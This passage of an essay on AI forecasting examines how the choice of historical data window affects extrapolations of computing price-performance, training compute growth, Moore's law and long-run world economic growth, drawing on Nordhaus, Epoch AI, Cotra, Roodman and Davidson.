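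Scoring forecasters is also different from scoring windows, because few forecasters say which data they used. A low forecast can come from using a long window, expecting an S-curve or not extrapolating at all. Epoch AI found that some people who underestimated progress on Cybench had reasoned that the test was hard and ignored its past scores.

Forecast errors were less one-sided for other groups and measures. The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey expected rapid progress, and their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their revenue forecast was far too low, at $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. Todd also cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own research, so forecasts could also overestimate acceleration. A window that works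 well for forecasting benchmarks may work badly for practical tasks, where Naam found slower growth than METR's trend implies.

Some questions have no past series on which to test a window. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that nobody had solved. He was unsure whether FrontierMath scores were evidence about unsolved problems, and fitting more or fewer years of those scores would not have settled that.

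## Worked case: the cost of computing and the growth of AI training runs

Records of computing go back much further than AI benchmarks. Forecasters have publicly extrapolated from these records since the 1960s, often using data from different years and machines, so we can now check many of their choices against what happened.

### Moore's forecast and his revision

Moore's law began with a very short run of data, just five points according to EEJournal. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) counted the components, such as transistors and resistors, on the chip with the lowest cost per component. The number had roughly doubled every year to about 50, and he extended this trend to predict 65,000 components in 1975.

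He also checked whether anything would stop the trend. Manufacturers were already precise enough to fit 65,000 components on a quarter of a square inch, and he saw no fundamental obstacle in faulty chips or heat. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but expected it to hold for at least ten years.

The forecast roughly held. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, drew a new chart that ended with a 16,384-bit memory chip, close to the old line. But the new chart showed the most complex chips on sale instead of those with the cheapest components, and this kind of memory packs its parts about as tightly as possible. The change of measure may have made the forecast look more accurate than it was.

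Moore then split the growth since 1959 into its causes. The third column below converts his figures into doublings a year.

| Cause | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings a year | Moore's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 0.27 | Continues |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 0.31 | Continues |
| Less wasted space on the chip | about 100-fold | 0.42 | At most another factor of 4 |

The largest contribution was almost used up because little wasted space remained. The other two add up to 0.58 doublings a year, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, slightly slower than his figures imply.

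The count had not yet slowed when Moore made this forecast, so he could not have reached it by extrapolating from any span of past data. In his speech, he based it on the exhaustion of one cause of past growth. The Computer History Museum's *1965* instead attributes the revision to newer data that included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories.

The revision did well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in November 2000, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. That is a doubling every 2.05 years. Yearly doubling would have led to 1.2 trillion transistors, about 29,000 times too many. (The book gives the growth as 34% a year, which is the logarithmic rate b. The ordinary percentage is 40%.)

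Many people quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but that figure appears in neither of Moore's papers. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) also used it at first, as shown by the original wording quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. OpenAI later changed the figure to two years. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months gives 102-fold growth, while doubling every two years gives 32-fold growth.

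### Price-performance since 1850

Buyers care more about computing per dollar than about component counts. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) assembled 235 observations, from hand calculation in 1850 to personal computers in 2006. He had to link several performance tests together, which could have compounded errors, so he ran a direct check. On his index, one PC was 410 billion times as fast as hand calculation, and in a test of simple addition and multiplication it was 470 billion times as fast.

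A dollar bought about seven trillion times as much computing in 2006 as in 1850, an average increase of 21% a year, but growth was close to that average in hardly any part of the period. In Nordhaus's regression, costs fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 45% a year (in logarithms) over the following decade. He used a Chow test to date the break to 1944, although neighbouring years fit about as well. Searching for the date, as he did, usually calls for caution, but the change is so large that there is little doubt the trend broke.

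The data from before 1945 are poor. Only 12 early technologies had reasonably reliable prices and performance figures, and estimates of performance differ by up to a factor of three. An error of that size hardly affects a trillionfold trend, but it could easily distort the small changes before the war.

The series also contains a misleadingly slow decade, from 1975 to 1985, when costs fell by only 22% a year in logarithms. A forecaster who extended that decade's trend would have expected a dollar to buy 9 times as much computing in 1995 as in 1985, and one who used all the data since 1945 would have expected 38 times as much. The regression implies that it bought about 1,700 times as much, so the forecast from the longer window was closer but still too low by a factor of 44.

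Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown began or what caused it. A change in the mix of machines in his sample may have contributed. The median machine had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers had entered the data.

Kurzweil's chart of price-performance shows smooth acceleration, with no wartime break. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an update of the chart, shows price-performance doubling every two years overall and every year for the past 35 years. The investor Steve Jurvetson extended the chart again in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) and reported a 10^21-fold gain, or a doubling every 1.8 years. If price-performance doubled yearly over the last 35 years, it must have doubled about every 2.7 years before that.

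Jurvetson plots a frontier series, which leaves out thousands of machines that lie below the line, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. The top right point is a prediction for 2026, based on what an existing chip might achieve with a newer manufacturing process. It can't be evidence that the trend has continued, and it is at the end of the series, where a single point has the most influence on a fitted slope.

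In 2017, AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* looked only at recent hardware. It estimated that the price of computing on graphics chips was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, much slower than the tenfold fall every 4 years over the previous quarter century or every 8 years over 75 years. A second dataset, of results on a test called Passmark, gave a tenfold fall every 12 years.

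Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, explains why the short window was harder to measure. Data points that are wrong by a factor of a thousand can still reveal a trend that spans fifteen powers of ten, but an error of a factor of three could hide several years of recent progress. AI Impacts' researchers repeatedly got unbelievable results and then looked for the mistakes behind them. They warn that this makes errors that produce believable results more likely to remain.

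Neither dataset showed a slowdown within its own years. The apparent break came from comparing a slow, steady trend in graphics chips with older series that used different machines and tests. Grace noted that many of her prices were lower than an extension of the old trends, even though they were falling more slowly, which is a symptom of bad splicing.

The table puts all the rates into ordinary percentages and extends each for ten years.

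| Source | Data window | Hardware | Growth in computing per dollar | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1850–2006 | Hand calculation to PCs | 21% a year | 7-fold |
| Nordhaus | 1945–1980 | Computers | 45% | 40-fold |
| Nordhaus | 1980–2006 | Computers | 90% | 600-fold |
| Jurvetson | 128 years to 2024 | Record machines of any type | 46% | 44-fold |
| *Moore's Law over 125 Years* | 35 years to 2023 | Record machines of any type | 100% | 1,000-fold |
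| AI Impacts | 75 years | Computers | 33% | 18-fold |
| AI Impacts | 25 years | Computers | 78% | 320-fold |
| AI Impacts | About 2007–2017 | Graphics chips | 15–26% | 4- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 49% | 54-fold |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to mid-2024 | The same | 6% | 1.8-fold |
| Epoch AI | Mid-2024 to 2025 | The same | about 100% | 1,000-fold |

The last three rows come from a single three-year series. Epoch AI attributes the change of pace to chip generations. Buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100 through mid-2024, then moved to its successor, Blackwell. The measured trend therefore reflects mainly small price cuts if the window lies within one generation, and mainly the jump between generations if it covers a changeover. Even the three-year fit includes only one full changeover, so its 90% interval of 36% to 66% probably understates the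 uncertainty about the next decade.

Weighting by spending also matters. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, while Google's TPU v6e chip offered 3.6 × 10^12 per dollar. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but prices Nvidia's at a sale price that includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

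### How the projections fared

Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips gives a rough test of the 2017 figures. A dollar spent on the GB300 buys 37 times as much computing as one spent on the P100 did nine years earlier, or 49% more each year. Extending AI Impacts' recent trend would have predicted a gain of 4 to 8 times, and extending its 25-year trend a gain of 178 times. Averaging the growth rates from the 25-year trend and the Passmark data would have predicted 32 times, which is surprisingly close. But AI Impacts measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI also counts circuits that do the simpler arithmetic AI needs, so the recent trend may have been less wrong than it looks.

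*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* makes a bolder forecast from Kurzweil's chart. It adds a 2023 graphics card and draws a curve whose doubling time had already fallen to 0.93 years and was still shrinking. The curve implies roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, while recent exponential trends imply a tenfold gain. The paper argues that each type of hardware follows its own S-curve, so recent data cover only one type and miss the next.

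Two years of data do not clearly favour either forecast. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that the average dollar bought about 2.6 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023. If growth was steady, the tenfold forecast required a factor of 1.9 by then, and the thousandfold forecast required at least 4.4.

The author also wrote that ten-year exponential forecasts would have been consistently wrong throughout the past century, by a growing margin. Nordhaus's data contradict this. In 1975, extending the previous decade's trend would have predicted a 38-fold gain by 1985, but the actual gain was 9-fold. When a commenter asked about the fit, the author said the curve was drawn by eye.

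### Clock speed and transistor counts

Of these series, clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, flattened most clearly. In Nordhaus's data, the median rose from 182 million cycles a second in the 1990s to 1.8 billion in 2000–2006, or about 32% a year. Extending that growth rate for ten years from 2003 gives 29 billion cycles a second, but desktop processors in 2013 ran at around 4 billion.

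Nordhaus's averages could not have warned anyone, because the stall around 2004 fell inside his last block of years. The physics could have. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its electrical capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, C falls to 0.7, and f can rise by a factor of 1.4. If V also falls to 0.7, each transistor uses half as much power, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter. Moore had pointed out this benefit in 1965. By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With V fixed, the same step doubles the heat from each square millimetre.

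Transistors kept shrinking, so the number on each chip kept rising. Designers used the extra transistors for more processor cores and specialised circuits instead of faster clocks. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that AI chips' performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 36% a year, thanks to more transistors and designs tailored to AI. Simpler number formats added further gains.

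Whether a trend shows a plateau can depend on the type of arithmetic measured. AI Impacts found that the amount of double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64 bits per number, that a dollar bought had not increased in five years. Chip makers were probably giving up double precision, which graphics and AI rarely need, in favour of single precision.

"Moore's law is dead" is therefore a fair description of clock speed since 2004 and, if "dead" means slower than before, of the pace that AI Impacts found for graphics chips in 2017. It is also fair to say that the law continues for Jurvetson's record machines, which move to a new type of hardware whenever the old one falls behind. He calls another 20 years of the same trend the best assumption for business planning, but that claim is about computing per dollar from whatever technology comes next. A company that depends on ordinary processors could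 see much less improvement.

We can't infer much from either claim about technologies outside computing. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* gives the example of intercontinental travel, whose speed rose 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 in 1958 and has hardly changed since.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

Training compute has grown much faster than price-performance, because developers also spend more. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis of 15 AI systems, Amodei and Hernandez estimated that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. The first system was AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used the most compute, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

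OpenAI chose well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time". It left several results that used less compute out of the fit and listed them separately. One was the June 2017 Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It took about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet, which corresponds to a doubling every 14 or 15 months. The selection suits a question about the largest runs, but it is little help in estimating how much compute an important discovery needs.

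OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012, whose compute doubled about every two years. The longer series showed a break around 2012, but OpenAI still thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the fast trend would stop soon. It also thought spending could sustain the trend for several more years, since the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

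*On AI and Compute* reports a counterargument by Ryan Carey. Computing per dollar was doubling 4 to 12 times more slowly than training compute, so most of the growth had to come from bigger budgets, and even companies the size of Google could not keep that up for more than about two and a half years. (The range of 4 to 12 corresponds to AI Impacts' 25-year and recent trends.)

The arithmetic supports Carey. If computing doubled every 3.4 months, it would grow 11.5-fold a year, and costs would rise almost eightfold a year even if a dollar bought 49% more computing each year. The cost of hardware for a training run would rise from $5 million in 2018 to $800 million after two and a half years and, after six years, to $1 trillion, the world's entire hardware budget.

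The fast trend ended even sooner than he expected. By OpenAI's figures, training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in October 2017. The 3.4-month trend implied about 550 times as much by May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

### Longer windows and the AlphaGo models

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) covers 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. Starting the later period in 2010 instead of 2012 hardly changed the result. In their summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues give a central figure of about six months for the later period, based on roughly ten times as much data as OpenAI had.

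The difference comes mainly from a drop in level between two periods, not from the extra data. In the larger dataset, a line fitted only to the years that OpenAI covered gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, and one fitted to the years from the end of 2017 to early 2022 gives 4.5 months. A single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, slower than either, because the first line ends at 10^21 operations and the second starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. The drop occurs because the early series ends with a few enormous models and the later one begins with many ordinary ones.

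Sevilla and his coauthors therefore defined a third era, in which a group of very large models split off from the rest around 2015 or 2016. Compute for that group doubled only about every ten or eleven months. They thus replaced OpenAI's single steep line with two shallower ones and a jump between them.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tested how two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, affect the estimated growth in training compute. For models that ranked among the ten largest at release, a single trend line fitted from 2010 rises 5.3-fold a year with or without them. But the data strongly favour a slowdown around 2018, and when the fit allows for one, growth after the slowdown is 4.2-fold a year without the two models and 3.3-fold with them. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of 11.

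Their position in the series explains why. AlphaGo Zero was near the end of OpenAI's 2018 chart and made the line steeper. In a series that runs to 2024, it is near the start of the recent stretch, where it makes the line flatter. Allowing the line to jump in level as well as change slope reduces the problem. Growth is then 4.8-fold without the two models and 4.4-fold with them.

Epoch AI leaves these systems out because they played games and spent most of their compute on simulated matches. That reason is weaker now than it was in 2024, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. Publishing both results, as Epoch AI did, is safer than choosing one.

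The choice of which models to count matters as much. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Much of this growth was catching up, because language models began small and reached the size of the largest AI systems only around 2020. Among the ten largest language models, compute grew about fivefold a year after mid-2020.

The table starts from GPT-3 and extends five trends to two later models, Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025).

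| Trend | Growth a year | Operations, December 2023 | Operations, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1959–2012 | 1.4-fold | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| OpenAI, from 2012 | 11.5-fold | 2 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^28 |
| Epoch AI, notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, ten largest models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9-fold | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, to 2022 | 4-fold | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
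| Epoch AI's estimates of the real figures | | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

Extrapolating from OpenAI's two eras gave the worst forecasts, one too high and the other too low. The fit by Sevilla and colleagues was almost exactly right, but it had the advantage of data up to 2022. Someone with only pre-GPT-3 data could have averaged the growth rates for notable and very large models to get 4.7-fold growth a year. That rate gives a forecast for Grok 4 of 8 × 10^26, about 60% too high.

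In May 2024 Epoch AI recommended assuming that training compute would grow four- to fivefold a year. Its check against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra was partly circular, because the data behind the estimate included both models. Grok 4 is a fairer test. It came 19 months after Gemini Ultra and used ten times as much compute, which is 4.3-fold growth a year.

### Whether fivefold growth can last

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. The choice of data points has little effect on estimates of recent growth. In Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition*, the rate is about the same for the top 5, 10 or 15 models and for start dates from 2017 to 2019.

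Moore's 1975 method is a better guide to how long this growth can last than changing the window again. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and computing per dollar 1.49-fold, so the computing used in training is growing 5.2-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, about three-quarters of that growth comes from spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so growth in spending appears to have sped up.

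Developers also train for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that the largest will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). If training times then stop growing and nothing makes up for it, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year. Over ten years, that would reduce total growth by a factor of 29. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

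The supply of chips may limit the growth of training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate while the largest runs need 3.6 times as much computing power each year, their share of the stock rises by more than 40% a year. The share can't keep rising that fast for long, although the two rates cover different years and the current share may be small.

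Budgets are still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure includes the compute used to run models for customers. Four more years of fourfold growth would bring its spending to about $10 trillion a year. Carey's objection to the 3.4-month trend therefore applies to this trend too, but a few years later.

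### Cotra's 2020 timelines report

The best-known AI forecast to depend on these rates is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She compared the compute that transformative AI might need with the compute a developer could afford each year. She assumed that computing per dollar would double about every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

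Her hardware rate, 32% a year, lies between AI Impacts' recent and 25-year trends. It is a little below Epoch AI's interval for 2023 to 2025, so it has been fairly accurate. Her assumption about budgets has been less accurate. Together with the hardware rate, it implies that training compute grows 1.9-fold a year after 2025, far below the recent fivefold rate. The spending figures for 2026 show no sign of such a slowdown.

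Cotra, like Carey, had good reason to expect growth in budgets to slow eventually, but she had to guess when, because no price-performance series could show it. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. Her forecast also depended on how quickly training methods would improve and on how much compute transformative AI would need, which was uncertain by many powers of ten. A better window for hardware prices would have moved her date by only a few years.

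## Worked case: economic growth over millennia or only since 1960

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times today's pace. How plausible this looks depends heavily on which years of data are used. World output has grown by about 3–5% a year since 1960, with no upward trend. Over the past 12,000 years, however, the growth rate has risen several hundredfold, and a curve fitted to the whole period reaches infinity around the middle of this century.

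### The hyperbola and its blow-up date

The long-run curve comes from the equation

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

where y is the size of the economy or population, t is time in years, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a·y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and y grows exponentially. If b is positive, growth speeds up as y gets larger, and the curve is a hyperbola. Starting from y₀, the solution is

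y = (y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time t_c = y₀^(−b)/(ab), when y becomes infinite. The growth rate at any earlier time t is 1/(b(t_c − t)), so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

*1960* (Alexander, 2019) gives an example with b = 1. A population of 100 million in the year 1 takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

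In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, and the choice of day suggests that they were partly joking. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved well before 2026.

### Kremer's loop and how it broke

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the hyperbola. In his model, more people produce more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. Suppose output is A·P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is the population and α is below 1 because land is limited. If population always grows until income per person is back at subsistence, A·P^(α−1) stays constant, so population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea,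 the growth rate of technology is proportional to P. The growth rate of population is then also proportional to P, which gives the hyperbola with b = 1. Kremer's estimates of b from population data were close to 1, at 1.03 and 1.22.

He also compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120, but Davidson notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that other causes could explain some of the ranking. Eurasia, for example, may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

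The loop works only if extra output leads to extra people. In rich countries this stopped around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Extra output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer made them more numerous. Alexander dates the end of hyperbolic growth to 1960 and attributes it to this change. Machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing workers, but he points out that they couldn't produce new inventions.

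World output grew 5.0% a year in the 1960s and 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019. Slower population growth directly accounts for a little over half of the difference, before counting any loss of ideas.

### Roodman's model of the last 12,000 years

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful fit of this kind in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each producing $400 a year in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Most of the early figures are population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence.

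He added random shocks to the hyperbola. In his model, a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which then changes its later growth. This matters because the data points are up to 5,000 years apart, and shocks accumulate in the gaps. He simulated 10,000 histories from the same starting point, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the model is run forward from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range reflects only uncertainty about the model's constants, not future random shocks or the possibility that the model is wrong.

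The accompanying paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, lists the data and the fitted constants, including b = 0.55. The table compares actual growth in each period with the rate the fitted equation gives for that period's average output.

| Period | Actual growth a year | Fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
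| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.36% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2019 | 3.5% | 5.6% |

The equation fits the overall acceleration, but its errors stay in the same direction for long periods. Actual growth was slower than the equation predicts from 1 to 1700, faster from 1820 to 1970, and slower again after 1990. By 2019 the equation implies growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate.

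In Roodman's backtest, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions from data up to 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and all four values since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. These results count against Alexander's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution may have been no departure from the long-run trend. Roodman's method also often fails to produce a fit from data that end before about 1500, which casts doubt on Alexander's claim that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome could have extrapolated to the early 21st century.

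The blow-up date has also moved later. When Roodman ended his series at 2000, the median date was 2031, 31 years after the last data point. With data to 2019, it is 2047, 28 years after the last data point.

Starting the series in 1 million BCE instead of 10,000 BCE changes the median date by 6 to 13 years. Using annual data after 1950, instead of data from roughly every ten years, delays it by 19 to 26 years. So even in a fit to 12,000 years of history, the weight given to the last 70 years affects the median date more than whether the data start before 10,000 BCE.

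### Hanson's eras and Garfinkel's objection

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of exponential eras. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fits world output over two million years with combinations of exponential curves, one version of which has separate curves for hunting, farming and industry. In the simplest version, output is their sum:

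y = c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t) + c₃e^(g₃t)

In a sum of exponentials, the fastest-growing term starts out too small to notice but eventually dominates. Growth then settles at that term's rate and never becomes infinite, so the sum fits the steady growth of recent decades better than a hyperbola does.

Steady growth in the industrial era doesn't rule out another acceleration. In Hanson's fit, each era multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, so another hundredfold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to about ten weeks. Hanson thinks the pattern weakly suggests that such an era could begin within a century, but it rests on just two transitions.

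Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the ancient data are too poor to show steady acceleration. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined archaeological evidence and found that the better-grounded datasets are a slightly poor fit to a hyperbola. He thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, with no long acceleration before it, explains the evidence at least as well.

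The slight early acceleration in Roodman's figures depends on the estimate of output in 1 CE. Output grew 0.073% a year from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.083% a year from then to 1500. If output in 1 CE was 50% higher than estimated, the rates become 0.081% and 0.056%, which is a slowdown. The population database that Roodman used to judge reliability gives a margin of 75% either way for that year.

Roodman tested how much errors in the old data matter by raising or lowering the whole series, with the largest changes in the earliest years. This moved the median blow-up date only to 2043 or 2050. But the test shifts all the ancient estimates in the same direction, so it doesn't cover the case where one is too high and the next too low.

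The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of Garfinkel's criticism of the ancient data but not his conclusion. He replied that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that three exponentials fit those centuries badly even though they have more adjustable constants. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, although any positive b produces an infinite value at a finite date. Roodman's own estimate of b is 0.55. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that those episodes may all be over.

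Garfinkel's objection is a good reason to give the years before 1500 little weight. It is a weaker objection to the claim that growth rates can change greatly, because nobody disputes that growth accelerated between 1700 and 1950. Whether the cause of that acceleration could return remains an open question.

### Davidson's argument that AI could restore the loop

Davidson, in a 2021 report also written for Open Philanthropy, thinks world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He doesn't simply extend Roodman's curve, because it depends on extra output still leading to more people. But if AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce both goods and ideas.

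A standard growth model shows why this would matter. Let output be A·K^0.3·L^0.7, where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. If people invest a share s of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate

s·A·(L/K)^0.7

When the number of workers is fixed, every doubling of capital cuts (L/K)^0.7 by a factor of 1.62, so technology, A, has to improve by the same factor to keep growth steady. But if machines can do every job, labour can grow along with capital. L/K then stays constant, and growth speeds up whenever technology improves.

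One objection is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the difficulty of research rises roughly with the cube of the technology level. At a given pace of progress, doubling the number of researchers then sustains a technology level only about 1.25 times as high. That is less than the 1.62 needed with a fixed workforce, so growth slows. With machines doing the work, there is no such minimum, so harder research weakens the acceleration but doesn't stop it, as long as technology can keep improving.

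A more serious objection is that some essential tasks may resist automation. Suppose people spend 10% of their working time on such tasks, and every product needs them. Automating everything else can then raise output at most tenfold, however fast the machines are. Davidson accepts that such bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth, but notes that growth might still be very fast for a while. At 30% a year, a tenfold rise would take almost nine years.

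He put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He combined a chance of over 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a chance of over one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. The first estimate dates from June 2021 and now looks low, because AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected. The second depends on regulation, raw materials, physical experiments and how quickly people adopt new technology, and benchmark scores are weak evidence about any of these.

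### The case for the recent window

Economists who rely on recent data have better measurements and a long, steady trend. Income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, mass production and computers all automated work during that time without causing a lasting acceleration. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that world income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. The survey gave them growth rates for the twentieth century but not the longer history, and it included no question about explosive growth.

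Davidson also cites work by Nordhaus, who looked in economic statistics for early signs of an AI-driven acceleration and didn't find them. Davidson takes this as evidence against explosive growth within about 20 years, but not against it later in the century.

Some economists think even exponential growth is too optimistic. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) study total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour don't explain. They find that it rises by constant amounts, so its percentage growth keeps falling, which corresponds to b = −1 in the equation for the hyperbola. They also find that this additive model gives useful long-term forecasts, while the exponential one doesn't.

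That result supports a forecast of slowing growth only if the yearly gains stay the same size. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), looked further back and found that the gains increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A forecaster who fits only the years since 1930 assumes that there won't be a fourth increase.

The start date matters within the recent data too. World output grew 5.0% a year in the 1960s, 3.8% in the 1970s, 3.1% in both the 1980s and the 1990s, 3.9% in the 2000s and 3.6% in the 2010s. A forecaster would see a slowdown in the data since 1960 but a slight acceleration in the data since 1980. Neither trend will necessarily last, because some of the growth came from poorer countries such as China catching up.

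### Why the cause matters more than the fit

The hyperbola fits 12,000 years of output well, and a constant growth rate fits recent decades well. If world output grows 3.5% a year from 2019, it reaches about $190 trillion in 2047, the year in which Roodman's median forecast has output becoming infinite. We can't settle a disagreement this large by choosing the curve that fits better, because each fits its own period reasonably well.

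A theory of why growth stopped accelerating can help more with choosing how much data to use. If it stopped because extra output no longer produced extra people, the older data come from an economy that no longer exists. That is a reason to use only the recent data for as long as people do most of the work and research, but it isn't a reason to forecast steady growth. Davidson thinks recent growth probably depended on a rising number of researchers, which can't keep rising as fast once population growth slows. If research is as hard as Bloom and his coauthors estimate, increasing the number of researchers by 1% a year would raise the level of technology by only about 0.3% a year.

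This theory also explains why growth in income per person hardly changed in the United States even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. A larger share of people went into research, which made up for the slower population growth, but that share can't rise forever.

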